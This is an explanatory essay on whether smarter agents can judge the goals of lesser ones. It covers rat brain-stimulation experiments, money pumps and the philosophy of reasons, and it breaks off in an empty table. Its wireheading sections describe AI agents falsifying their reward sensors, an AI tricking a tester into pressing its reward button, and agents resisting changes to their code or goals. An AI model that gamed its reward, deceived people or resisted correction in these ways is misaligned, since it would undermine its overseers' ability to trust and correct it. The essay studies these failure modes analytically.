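# Can More Intelligent Agents Reliably Judge the Goals of Less Intelligent Ones?

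## What does it mean to judge another agent's goals?

People sometimes conclude that another creature wants the wrong thing. A researcher who watches a rat press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain may decide that something has gone wrong with the rat's aims. A doctor may think the same of a patient who refuses medicine. In both cases one agent (anything that has goals and acts on them) knows more or reasons better than another, and finds fault with the other's goals on that basis. The more capable agent is the judge, and the other is the judged agent. The judge could be a person, an AI system, a superintelligence (a hypothetical intellect far beyond any human one), or an improved version of the judged agent itself.

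Judging an agent's goals can mean finding out what they are, assessing whether they are defective, or expecting the agent to accept the judge's conclusion, as a doctor expects a patient to accept a diagnosis. Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the next. A confidence trickster often knows precisely what his victim wants, but that does not make him a good judge of whether the victim should want it. An honest doctor can be right that a habit is killing her patient, but the patient may have no good reason to believe her if he has heard equally confident warnings from several quacks and cannot tell her apart from them.

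### Goals and intelligence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it believes that this will serve another goal. Filing a tax return is an instrumental goal for nearly everyone who does it because, as Nick Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will*, it averts trouble that would get in the way of their other aims. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Humans often seem to value their own survival partly for its own sake. An artificial agent might not, but it might still protect itself because it can do more towards its goal if it continues to exist. Someone who saw only the self-protection could not tell whether the agent valued survival for its own sake.

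An instrumental goal rests on a belief about what it will lead to, so a judge with better information can object to the goal by showing that the belief is false. This objection does not apply to a final goal, which does not rest on such a belief.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which does not include skill at choosing good ends. He illustrates this distinction with an imaginary man from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), who cares in the ordinary way about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. When planning ahead, the man will accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid the mildest pain on any other day, though once Tuesday comes he minds the agony as anyone would. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but observes that the man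 could still be intelligent, because he could be excellent at planning.

The orthogonality thesis rests on this definition. It claims that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. If it is true, there could be an enormously powerful artificial mind whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom attaches some limits. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns which combinations are possible in principle, not how hard they would be to build. Philosophers dispute the thesis, but if it holds, a judge's intelligence does not guarantee that the judge's own goals are good, though the two might still tend to go together in the agents that actually exist.

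*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) rejects such a narrow definition of intelligence. It argues that intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates behaviour, as "health" does for bodies, and that defining it therefore requires deciding which abilities are worth having. It cites OpenAI's charter, which defines artificial general intelligence by performance at "economically valuable work", a choice that treats other work as less valuable. It finds a similar choice in definitions that leave out physical tasks. The argument applies to the judge, because anyone who calls one agent more intelligent than another has already taken a position on what counts as doing well.

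Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual argument for existential risk from AI relies on two different senses of "intelligence". Its premise about machines outgrowing human control needs general intelligence, while its other premise, the orthogonality thesis, needs only instrumental intelligence, so the two do not combine into a valid argument. Häggström (2021) disputes this conclusion. People can confuse the two senses in the same way when they decide whether to trust a judge. If a system is good at predicting markets or proving theorems, they may call it intelligent and then credit it with insight into what is worth wanting, even though success at those tasks is not evidence of that insight.

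A large advantage of the narrow definition of intelligence is that it leaves open whether more intelligent agents judge goals well. If "intelligence" included wisdom about ends, they would do so by definition, and we would learn nothing about any particular clever agent. The drawback is that the narrow definition may leave out the ability needed to judge goals.

### By whose standard?

To call a goal defective, a judge needs a standard that the goal fails to meet. Moral realism is the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks or wants. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) describes the corresponding view about reasons for action: facts about what a person has reason to do are prior to the person's deliberation, which can get them wrong. Expressivists and Kantian constructivists reject realism in different ways. Expressivists hold that a sentence such as "you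 ought not to do that" expresses a desire or plan and is not literally true or false. Kantian constructivists accept that some norms bind everyone who acts, but they hold that these norms come from the agents' own wills and not from independent facts.

Some writers use the term "realism" more loosely. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on the reference site Arbital, presents a theory in which "right" refers to whatever a person's present way of deciding would arrive at if they had more knowledge, had heard more arguments and understood themselves better. The article counts this as realism because a person can be mistaken about what is right. This claim is weaker than realism as defined above, because the standard comes from the minds of those who use the word, and creatures with very different minds would be asking a different question.

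A judge can avoid much of this dispute by criticizing a goal internally, by standards the judged agent already holds, rather than externally, by standards the agent need not share. This distinction derives from one that the philosopher Bernard Williams (1979) drew in *Internal and external reasons* between two ways of understanding the statement that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal reading, the statement is false unless the action would serve one of the person's motives, but on the external reading it can be true whatever those motives are.

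Williams takes his example from Henry James's story "Owen Wingrave". Owen's family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, however long he thought it over. His family would not withdraw their claim if they learned this, so they must mean it externally. Williams counts a broad range of motives as internal, including loyalties, emotional reactions, habits of evaluation and long-term projects, and they need not be selfish. They also change as the person deliberates. For example, someone may stop wanting a thing once he vividly pictures having it. An internal critic may therefore appeal to what a person would want after thinking, as well as to what he wants now.

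Internal criticism requires few assumptions about value. A judge who doubts that objective values exist can still point out that a plan will not work, that one aim frustrates another that the agent cares about more, or that a desire depends on a false belief. But as Wallace and Kiesewetter note, the principle that one should take the means to one's ends is itself a norm, and it applies to people whether or not they want to comply with it. A sceptic about all norms would have to reject this principle too. Internal criticism is a good place to start because most people will accept the principle.

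### The glass of bleach

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, has discussed a person who reaches for a glass of bleach, believing it is water. The judge is a bystander who knows what is in the glass and does all three tasks well.

The judge must find out what the person wants, and behaviour alone doesn't settle this. When she reaches for a glass of bleach that she believes is water, her action is equally consistent with wanting to drink water and wanting to drink whatever is in that glass. A judge who treated every action as proof of a preference for its result would have to conclude that she wanted bleach. Wallace and Kiesewetter make the general point that theories which infer preferences from choices in this way treat almost anything a person does as an attempt to get what she most wants, which leaves no room for mistakes. Yudkowsky says something similar about prediction. An accurate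 model of the person will correctly predict that she drinks the bleach, but this won't help her. To be useful, the model has to separate what she wants for its own sake from what she believes about the world. The judge can then keep her wants, replace her false belief about the glass with the true one, and conclude that she would put the glass down.

The separation is easy in this case because nearly everyone who reaches for a drink is thirsty and wants to stay well, and the person would confirm this if asked.

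The judge then only has to check whether drinking from this glass, an instrumental goal, serves the final goal behind it, and it does not. Williams describes a nearly identical case, in which a man who wants a gin and tonic is about to mix one from a bottle of petrol that he thinks is gin. Williams says that the man has no reason to drink it, although he thinks he does, and that if he drinks it he acts rationally relative to his false belief. So the judge has found that the person with the glass is mistaken about the liquid in it, but has found nothing wrong with her reasoning or with what she ultimately cares about. The judge reaches this assessment by using her own final goal as the standard, without relying on the judge's values.

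The judge needs to know only what is in the glass, and does not have to be more intelligent than she is. A child who saw someone fill the glass could give the same warning, while a brilliant chemist who had not seen it might drink.

The remaining question is whether the bystander should be believed. The person has good grounds to listen, since the warning appeals to something she already wants and she can check it by smelling the glass or looking for the bottle. She may also put the glass down merely because she trusts the speaker. That would be deference, which means adopting another agent's conclusion because that agent reached it, without following the reasons oneself. Williams allows that people act on an authority's word with no idea what the reason is, but he regards such cases as secondary to those in which the person knows the reason. A correct judgment may also lack credibility.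 Suppose the bystander is a practical joker who has cried "bleach" over a dozen glasses of water. Even if he has identified her goal and assessed her plan correctly this time, his word alone gives her little reason to believe him, though she can still smell the glass.

### When the person knows what is in the glass

Now change one fact. The person knows that the glass contains bleach, knows what bleach does, and wants to drink it anyway.

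The judge should first doubt the description. She may believe that bleach cures some illness, in which case she still has a false belief, just a different one, and the earlier criticism still applies. Or she may be in acute distress and would later be glad that someone had stopped her. Her wish then conflicts with much else that she cares about, and the judge can appeal to that. In real life one of these explanations is very often true, and a bystander has every reason to act as though it were. Williams discusses a milder example, a person who needs medicine but persistently denies any interest in his health. He suggests that when people tell this person he has a reason to take it, they may well be thinking that at some level he must want to be well. That is still an internal claim, but it is also a claim about what his goals are and may be false, so the judge needs evidence for it.

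Suppose, however, that the judge looks for such explanations and they all fail. The person has no false belief, no stronger wish that the drink would defeat, and no way to reason from her present motives to a different one. Williams stresses that these assumptions are strong and that people could seldom know they hold. If they do hold, the judge has no further difficulty finding out what she wants, but assessing it is hard. In the first case, the judge could take her final goal as the standard and find fault with her means. Here the final goal itself is in question, and she has no further goal to measure it against, so the judge must use a standard from outside her own goals.

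Williams thinks the judge can say little more at this point in the language of reasons. The judge may call the person imprudent, or say that things would go better if she wanted something else, and these can be sensible remarks. But once the judge has given up any appeal to her own motives, Williams thinks that calling her irrational is "bluff". Externalists about reasons disagree. As Wallace and Kiesewetter report, they hold that features of a person's situation can make an action worth choosing regardless of what she already wants, and that reflecting on those features can give her a new motive. If they are right, the judge may be correct that she has a reason to put the glass down, but the judge is then relying on a philosophical position that the first case did not require.

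A judge can start applying an outside standard to someone's goals without noticing. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe theories that "launder" desires before counting them. A modest version discards the desires that a person would lose if she were calm and well informed, which stays close to what she herself cares about. A bolder version also discards desires that are objectionable in themselves, even if they would survive full information. Both may look like minor corrections, but the bolder version relies on an outside standard, so a judge who uses it can no longer say that she is only helping people get what they want.

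It is unclear what greater intelligence would add. It could well help the judge search for hidden false beliefs and neglected wishes, but if the search finds none, skill at reasoning about means and ends can't help any further. If moral realism is true, there is a fact for the judge to discover, but an intelligent judge might still miss it. Bostrom allows that an agent could reason perfectly about means and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts. If realism is false, the external verdict expresses the values of the judge or of some group, and the person can fairly ask why those values should govern her.

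The judge's claim to be believed is also weaker here. The person being judged could smell the glass in the first case, but she has nothing comparable to check in this one. Her refusal to agree does not show that the judge is wrong. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary machine that wants only to produce paperclips. Moral arguments do not move it, and it makes no error of reasoning in ignoring them, but its indifference is not evidence about what is right. Her agreement would prove just as little, because an able judge may be very good at persuasion. Williams remarks that Owen Wingrave's family might have talked him into the army with moving speeches, and that this would not show that he had been thinking about the matter correctly.

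Most of the judgments a far more capable agent might make about human goals, or that humans make about a rat's, fall somewhere between the cases of these two glasses. When is a more capable agent correct to conclude that a less capable agent's goals are defective, what kind of ability does it need to be correct, and what reason does the judged agent have to believe it?

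## Why might a smarter agent see lesser goals as wireheading?

An agent wireheads when it drives up a signal of success instead of achieving what the signal is supposed to measure. The rat at the lever seems to do this without noticing anything is wrong. If a superintelligence understood people as well as people understand rats, it might find the same fault in human goals, though whether it would be right depends on what has gone wrong in the rat.

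### The rat at the lever

In 1953 the psychologist James Olds, at McGill University, tried to put an electrode into a part of a rat's brain that controls sleep, but missed. He gave the rat a mild shock through the electrode whenever it walked into one corner of a large box, and the rat kept going back to that corner. By the second day Olds could steer it almost anywhere in the box by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) quotes his account of what he tried next. He withheld food from the rat for 24 hours, then put it in a T-shaped runway with mash at the end of both arms. He stimulated its brain when it was halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to run to that spot, and it always stopped there instead of going on to the food.

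In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) then let rats deliver the current themselves. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the design. Over two consecutive days, each rat spent three hours in a box where pressing a lever sent current into its brain, and 30 minutes with the lever switched off. Olds and Milner divided the time into 30-second intervals and measured the share in which the rat pressed at least once. If the rat pressed more when the lever worked, they inferred that the current was rewarding, and if it pressed less, punishing. In rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, they judged the current's control to be extreme, "possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward previously used in animal experimentation". At some other sites the rats avoided the current, and at many it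 made no difference.

This score doesn't distinguish a rat that presses once in half a minute from one that presses fifty times. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gives hourly rates. A rat whose pedal did nothing pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident while looking out of the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal delivered a reward, the rate rose to 200 or more, and at the most effective sites it reached 5,000 to 7,000. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate.

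The rats also endured pain to get the current. Olds built a box with a lever at each end and an electrified grid between them. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross the grid to get three more at the other. Olds gradually made the grid more painful. Well-fed rats running for brain stimulation put up with far more pain than rats that had gone 24 hours without food and were running to eat.

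Olds tested whether the small box produced a compulsion in the rats by putting a pedal at the end of a maze. On the first run of the first day, the rats took more than 100 seconds to reach the pedal. On the first runs of the next three days, before receiving any current that day, they took about 50, 30 and 12 seconds. They had learned where the pedal was and went to it. In the experiments that Thompson quotes, a rat whose lever stopped working pressed it about seven times and then went to sleep. These rats seem to have been good at pursuing their goal, so if they had a defect, it was in the goal itself.

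The effect also depended on where the electrode was, so the popular picture of a rat that can't stop pressing is accurate for only some sites. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region that helps regulate hunger and other drives, kept pressing for as long as they physically could. Rats with electrodes further forward seemed to get enough. One of them pressed about 1,000 times an hour when Olds allowed it an hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when he allowed it the whole day.

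### Wanting and liking

The rats' pressing shows only that they would work for the current. They may not have enjoyed it, since later experiments suggest that animals can work hard for things they don't enjoy. Pleasure is still a natural explanation, and Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits the 1954 paper with having "brought pleasure into the brain".

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review this work, much of it their own. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so experimenters can measure liking separately from what the animal will work for. In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure, so Berridge and his colleagues expected rats without it to stop enjoying sugar. They destroyed 98 to 99 per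 cent of the dopamine in the relevant areas, and the rats never again ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord. But when the experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats licked their lips as normal rats do. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food, but they showed no more signs of liking it.

Robinson and Berridge therefore distinguish liking from "wanting". They use the quotation marks because they mean a pull towards a reward and its cues, which a person may feel even without consciously desiring the reward. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* adds that the brain circuits for liking are small and fragile, while those for "wanting" are large and robust, which may be one reason why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. However, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* calls the separation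 "apparent" and sets out Edmund Rolls's theory, in which the same goal explains both why an animal works for a reward and its emotion on receiving it. Even so, given the dopamine experiments, we can't safely infer pleasure from a rate of pressing.

This affects how a judge would see the rat. If the current gives the rat intense pleasure, a judge who thinks pleasure is good may find little wrong with the lever except that it keeps the rat from eating. If the current produces craving with little enjoyment, the rat is working for almost nothing. The judge couldn't tell which is happening from how fast the rat presses, because the speed would be the same in both cases.

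### The delusion box

Wireheading can also occur in agents that reason perfectly. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau analysed artificial agents with unlimited computing power. Ordinarily such an agent acts on the world and then receives an observation from it. Ring and Orseau added a device, the delusion box, between the world and the agent's senses. Each action now has two parts, an ordinary action on the world and a program *d* for the box. When the world sends out *w*, the box runs the program on it and the agent observes *d*(*w*). At first the program leaves everything unchanged, but the agent may replace it with any other. Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would use the box to falsify their own observations.

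A reward-seeking agent programs the box to report a reward of 1 every time, because each of its observations includes a reward between 0 and 1 and it tries to collect as much reward as possible. Suppose the agent believes the box exists with probability *p* and expects an average reward of *r* without using it. Using the box is worth at least *p*, since the agent gets full reward if the box exists and, at worst, nothing if it doesn't. Not using the box is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), since the agent gets *r* if the box exists and, at best, full reward if it doesn't. The agent is therefore certain to prefer using the box once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). For example, an agent that expects half the maximum reward without the box will use it if it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

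A goal-seeking agent succeeds when its observations match a certain pattern, and each step of delay halves the value of success, so it programs the box to produce the shortest matching sequence whenever this is quicker than doing the task. A prediction-seeking agent scores a point for every observation it predicts correctly. It can't always predict the real world, so it has the box show something it can always predict. A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself, so it avoids relying on the box.

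Only the knowledge-seeking agent does what its designers wanted. Ring and Orseau say that each of the others is "just doing its job" from its own perspective. They compare the reward-seeking agent to a human drug user, except that the agent loses none of its ability to reason or take in information, because it needs to falsify only the reward part of its observation.

More intelligence can make wireheading more likely. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that receives a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent program tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one realises that it can alter its sensor to always report a win.

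Everitt and Hutter compare this program with one that has a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to states of the world. The reward agent chooses the action *a* that maximises its expected sensor reading, Σ *P*(*s*|*a*) *P*(*r*|*s*) *r*, where *s* is the resulting state of the world and *r* is the reading. The utility agent chooses the action that maximises Σ *P*(*s*|*a*) *u*(*s*), where *u*(*s*) is the value it now assigns to that state. The second formula does not include the sensor reading. A chess program that uses this formula expects no gain from altering its sensor, because it predicts that the pieces will stay where they are.

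Tomasik (2014) describes the difference as one of timing. An agent that scores an action by the standards it will have afterwards can give itself full marks by rewriting those standards. An agent that uses its present standards would count the rewrite as a loss, because it would stop working for the things it now values. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the same reason for not taking up methamphetamine. He expects that as an addict he would no longer value his health or his wife, and he values both now.

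The goal-seeking agent in Ring and Orseau's model shows that having a goal does not by itself prevent wireheading. Its goal concerns what it observes, so false observations satisfy it completely, whereas the utility agent's goal concerns the world. An agent with a goal about the world can still go wrong, because it needs an accurate model of its surroundings, as Hibbard points out, and might corrupt its goals by accident, as Tomasik allows. Tomasik calls his argument speculative and says he has heard of actual AI systems that wireheaded. His argument also gives an agent a reason to protect whatever goal it already has, even if that goal was poor from the start.

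### From the rat to human happiness

The case against human goals extends the judgment of the rat by analogy:

1. A rat that presses a lever for brain stimulation and passes up food has a defect in its goals.
2. People can see this defect because they understand what the rat's reward system is for. The rat cannot see it.
3. Human goals have a similar history. Evolution "built" humans to reproduce and gave them pleasures that used to lead to reproduction. Humans now pursue the pleasures and use contraception.
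4. A superintelligence would understand humans at least as well as humans understand rats.
5. So a superintelligence might see human pleasure, art or happiness as people see the lever, and it might be right.

Much of the material for the third premise comes from Tomasik, who describes humans as "in rebellion" against the goals that their genes "intended". He also reports a friend's suggestion that society is drifting towards wireheading through junk food, films, video games, and sex with birth control. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger has imagined a superintelligence that finds fault with the human drive to go on existing, which is more basic still.

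The conclusion contains two claims. The first, that a superintelligence *might see* human happiness as a lever, is easy to accept, since a mind with unfamiliar goals might see happiness in almost any way. The second, that it might be *right*, requires a standard by which happiness fails. The argument takes this standard from the word "for" in the second premise, where the standard appears to be a plain fact of biology.

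### The button and the inspector

In *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019), AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that wireheading is not a natural category. He imagines that developers have built an AI and invited a person to help test it. The person will press a button if the AI seems to be behaving well, and the AI's reward depends entirely on that button press. The AI tricks the person into pressing the button, which looks like a clear case of wireheading.

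Armstrong then supposes that the person is a meddlesome government inspector. The developers want the inspector to press the button and go away, so the AI does what they want when it tricks him into pressing it. The software and its behaviour are the same in both versions, but nobody would call the second one wireheading. In the first version, the button is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the good behaviour the developers really want. In the second, they really want the button pressed, and Armstrong calls maximising this "efficiency". He concludes that behaviour counts as wireheading only relative to an intended goal.

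His argument works because the two versions differ only in what the developers want. An observer could know all of the AI's code and exactly how the inspector's hand moved, and still not know whether the AI was wireheading. More intelligence would help only if it let the observer learn what the developers wanted.

Later in 2019, Armstrong gave a more exact definition in *Defining AI wireheading*. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards a goal, it manipulates a narrow channel that is supposed to measure the goal, so that the channel no longer measures it. His example is an AI rewarded for raising air pressure. The AI is wireheading if it rewrites its own reward counter, threatens the people who set the reward, or builds small domes around the world's barometers and pumps air into them. If it fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide to raise the pressure, the result is a disaster,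 but Armstrong counts this as a failure to do what people wanted, not as wireheading, because the AI has changed the atmosphere itself and left the barometers alone. He admits that the boundary is blurred, since the small domes could grow and merge until they covered the planet.

The later definition addresses one worry about the earlier post, that "wireheading" might mean no more than "doing something I dislike". To count as wireheading, an agent must take control of a small measuring device instead of the larger thing that the device measures. The definition still depends on an intended goal, and Armstrong repeats that an agent that maximises a score is not wireheading if the score is what we really want.

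By Armstrong's definition, much of human life would not be wireheading even if reproduction were the intended goal. Contraception fits the definition fairly well, because it lets a couple have the pleasure of sex while blocking the result that used to come with it. But a person who finds happiness in raising an adopted child or running a hospital changes a great deal outside her own head. If that is a failure by the standard of reproduction, it is more like the carbon dioxide example than the domes.

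### Whose goal?

The intended goal could belong to the process that made the agent, to the agent when it reflects, or to the judge. The table gives the result for each of four cases.

| Is it wireheading if the intended goal belongs to... | the process that made the agent? | the agent on reflection? | the judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat at the lever | Yes, if evolution's "goal" is survival and reproduction | Unknown; nobody can ask the rat | Yes for a judge who wants the rat to eat; no for one who wants to find out what it will work for |
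| Heroin addict | Yes, by the same standard | Yes if she wants to be free of the drug; no if she accepts the habit after thinking it over | Yes for her doctor; no for her dealer |
| Contraception | Yes, by the same standard | Usually no; the couple get what they intended | Yes only for a judge who thinks sex should lead to children |
| Human happiness | Yes, where it takes the place of reproduction | No for someone who wants happiness for its own sake; possibly yes for someone whose happiness rests on a falsehood she would hate to discover | Depends entirely on what the judge wants |

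Evolution has no intentions, so contraception cannot defeat them. Some genes spread and others did not, and the bodies that carried the successful ones ended up with certain desires. Tomasik says that humans carry out these inherited adaptations rather than aim at reproductive fitness itself. They want happiness for themselves and others, equality and so on, and these wants used to go together with having descendants. The analogy can still seem strong because all four cases give the same answer if we take an agent's goal from the process that made it.

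Even if the maker had real intentions, they would not determine whether the agent is malfunctioning. Suppose a couple have a child so that someone will inherit the farm, and the child becomes a musician. The parents may be disappointed, but the child is not malfunctioning, any more than Owen Wingrave was when he refused to join the army. The designers of an AI system do have intentions, and they can reasonably call the system defective when it fools its sensors. But they are judging it by what they wanted from it, and that criticism is external unless the system shares their goal.

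Tomasik considers whether human preferences, if people refined them far enough, would become a wish to make as many copies of their genes as possible, since that is what the preferences were tracking. He finds the idea troubling and rejects it for himself. He knows what his desires evolved to do, but says of spreading his genes that "this is not the purpose of my life".

If the goal belongs to the judge, the same behaviour can be wireheading for one observer and not for another. Olds was in the same position as the developers who want the inspector gone. He had built the apparatus to find out where in the brain an electric current would act as a reward, so he learned what he wanted to know from each press of the pedal, and would have been disappointed by a rat that ignored the pedal and ate its mash.

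### Evidence inside the agent

Whether the behaviour conflicts with the agent's own reflective goals doesn't depend on the judge's preferences, and in some cases the evidence is plain. In a comment on Armstrong's first post, Gordon Seidoh Worley argued that addicts often know exactly what they are doing and choose to feel good because that is what they want, so only an outsider who disapproves of their values would call it wireheading. Armstrong mostly agreed, but replied that addicts can also prefer, at various moments, not to have heroin. He gave the example of his own much milder addiction to news, saying he had done things while knowing before, during and after that he didn't want to do them.

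Robinson and Berridge describe the same conflict in more serious cases. In their theory, repeated drug use can make vulnerable people's dopamine systems overreact to anything associated with the drug. Their "wanting" grows while their liking stays the same or declines. They may feel intense urges to take the drug even though they sincerely want to quit, sometimes months or years after they stopped, when they no longer expect to enjoy it much. A judge can say that something has gone wrong with such a person's wants without appealing to evolution or the judge's own opinion of drugs, because the person has already said that she wants to stop. Armstrong's objection does not refute this internal criticism, because the intended goal is her own.

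The evidence has to come from the individual, though, because taking a drug does not by itself show that someone is divided against herself. Robinson and Berridge report that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and that many people who abuse drugs in their teens or twenties stop without help in their thirties or forties. A user who has considered the consequences and still prefers the drug may be making a mistake, but a judge would have to find it by other means. Someone who wants to quit may also change her mind by evening, and the judge then has to decide which wish represents her better. That decision is part of the wider problem of working out what an agent wants.

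An outsider can sometimes see a want that the agent can't. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said that both buttons delivered only placebo and that they were trying them equally, but they kept choosing the cocaine. The experimenter had a count of the presses and knew what was in the syringes, just as the bystander knew the glass held bleach, so she could recognize a motive that the users sincerely denied.

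The rat falls between the contented user and the addict who wants to quit. It can't report a wish to stop, and there is no good evidence that it has one. But in the T-shaped runway it was hungry, and it stopped short of food it would ordinarily have eaten. A judge can argue that the current overrode the rat's own desire for food. The judge would still need to show that hunger matters more to the rat than the current does, and everything the rat did suggests that at that moment it didn't. If "wanting" can greatly exceed liking, the rat's behaviour may be a bad guide to what is good for it, but then the judge is relying on a view about what is good for rats and not just on what this one pursued.

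### Applying the analogy to people

Unlike the rat, which doesn't know there is a wire in its head, many people who use contraception understand that sexual pleasure evolved because it led to children. Knowing this doesn't make them want the pleasure less or the children more. It usually gives them no reason, by their own standards, to change what they want, whereas the woman with the glass had a reason by her own standards to put it down when she learned that it held bleach. If a superintelligence could offer only this evolutionary history, it would be telling people something they already know and have decided not to be guided by.

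The cocaine users did not know what they were choosing, and people could well be similarly mistaken about other things they work hard for, such as promotions or an online audience. A superintelligence might also be able to show someone that her pursuit of status had become like the addict's pursuit of the drug, with a strong pull and little enjoyment. If she had been pursuing status because she believed it would make her happy, she would have reason to care about this discovery. The analogy with the rat gives good grounds for thinking that such discoveries are possible and that the person concerned might be the last to suspect them. However, each discovery would count against one particular goal by appealing to something else the person values, quite possibly her happiness, so together they could not show that happiness itself is like the rat's lever.

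An agent's resistance to the verdict would not show who is right. An agent that scores the future by its present goals will refuse to have those goals replaced, and the same disposition keeps Hibbard from taking methamphetamine. But Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the world can rewrite. Under fairly simple assumptions, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because any change to the code might end its perfect reward. A person who turned down a superintelligence's offer to correct her love of music could be protecting something she rightly values or just her access to a reward, and her refusal would look the same in either case.

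## Which faults in a goal can an outsider demonstrate?

A judge can learn little from an agent's resistance, so it needs evidence that doesn't depend on how the agent reacts. The best evidence is a fault by the agent's own standards. If a judge can show a man that he is paying to end up where he started, or that the thing he has devoted himself to doesn't exist, he can't dismiss this as a difference of taste. But he still won't know what to want instead, and intelligence helps far more with finding the fault than with choosing a new goal.

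### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose a university offers a man a choice of three jobs: a full professorship at $5,000 a year (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank costs him only $500. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot of money to him. In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy traces the example to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes.

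*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes how a corrupt dean could exploit these preferences. The man starts with contract A. The dean charges him $20 to swap A for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. The man agrees each time because he would rather pay $20 for the new contract than keep the old one. He ends up with the contract he started with and $60 less. His preferences have not changed, so the dean can repeat the swaps. After 83 rounds the man has lost $4,980, almost a year's salary.

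The dean needs only a list of the man's preferences to do this, not great intellect. The man need not be especially foolish either. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, describes a buyer choosing among three boxes of Christmas tree ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. She can tell two shades of a colour apart only when they are quite different. When she compares any two boxes, two of the colours look the same to her, so she decides by the third. Each comparison is sensible, but because a different colour decides each one, she can end up preferring the second box to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third.

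The usual reply is that the professor can keep both his preferences and his money. According to Levy, Frederic Schick pointed out that the professor may see what the dean is doing and refuse to continue, and Edward McClennen pointed out that he may resolve beforehand to avoid trades that would lead to his exploitation. Looking ahead also protects him against this series of offers. If he knows he would pay for the last swap, from B to A, he can see that accepting B will leave him with A and less money. He prefers C to that, so he stops at C.

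Gustafsson therefore changes the offers. The man holds A, and the dean tells him in advance what will happen. He can pay $20 now and keep A for good. If he refuses, the dean will offer him B in exchange for A, and if he refuses that too, the dean will offer him C. The man reasons backwards from the last offer, where he would take C because he prefers it to A. Refusing B would therefore mean getting C, and since he prefers B to C, he would take B. So if he refuses to pay, he will end up with B. He prefers A with $20 less to B, so he pays, although he could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

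The man could still keep his money by resolving to refuse all three offers and sticking to it. Gustafsson answers that when the last offer comes, the man will either turn down a contract he prefers, which is irrational, or no longer prefer it, in which case he has kept his money only by giving up the preferences under criticism. Rabinowicz is less sure that the argument succeeds. He devised a money pump that works on people with foresight, but it needs a persistent exploiter, and he doubts that being open to such exploitation is enough to prove someone irrational.

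The lost money may be only a symptom of a deeper fault. Levy quotes the philosopher David Lewis on a similar argument about betting. Lewis grants that swindlers are rare and that anyone who sees one coming can refuse to deal with him, but he thinks that anyone a swindler could exploit holds two contradictory opinions about the same transaction. The professor's corresponding fault would be that he can't settle on a job. If the dean offers him all three contracts at once, he will prefer another to whichever he picks. Gustafsson made this argument in 2013, and Levy objects that a person's preferences between pairs need not determine what he prefers among three. John Broome's character Maurice, for example, would rather visit Rome than climb in the Alps, rather climb than stay at home, and rather stay at home than visit Rome. He minds staying at home only when the alternative is climbing, because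 staying would then look cowardly. Given all three options, he can happily go to Rome.

An outsider who saw only Maurice's choices between pairs could report a fault that isn't there. So the judge should let the professor choose among all three contracts and see whether he keeps wanting to swap. If he does, the judge has found a fault that doesn't depend on a crooked dean. Some writers on AI make a much stronger claim. They cite theorems that supposedly prove that any agent which doesn't maximise expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) will choose strategies that are worse by its own standards. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no such theorems exist.

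Suppose the professor isn't content, and asks the judge what he should want. One way out is to decide how much salary each promotion is worth to him and add this to his pay. Here are three sets of figures he could adopt:

| Promotion to associate is worth | Further promotion to full is worth | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | New order | Preference he gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
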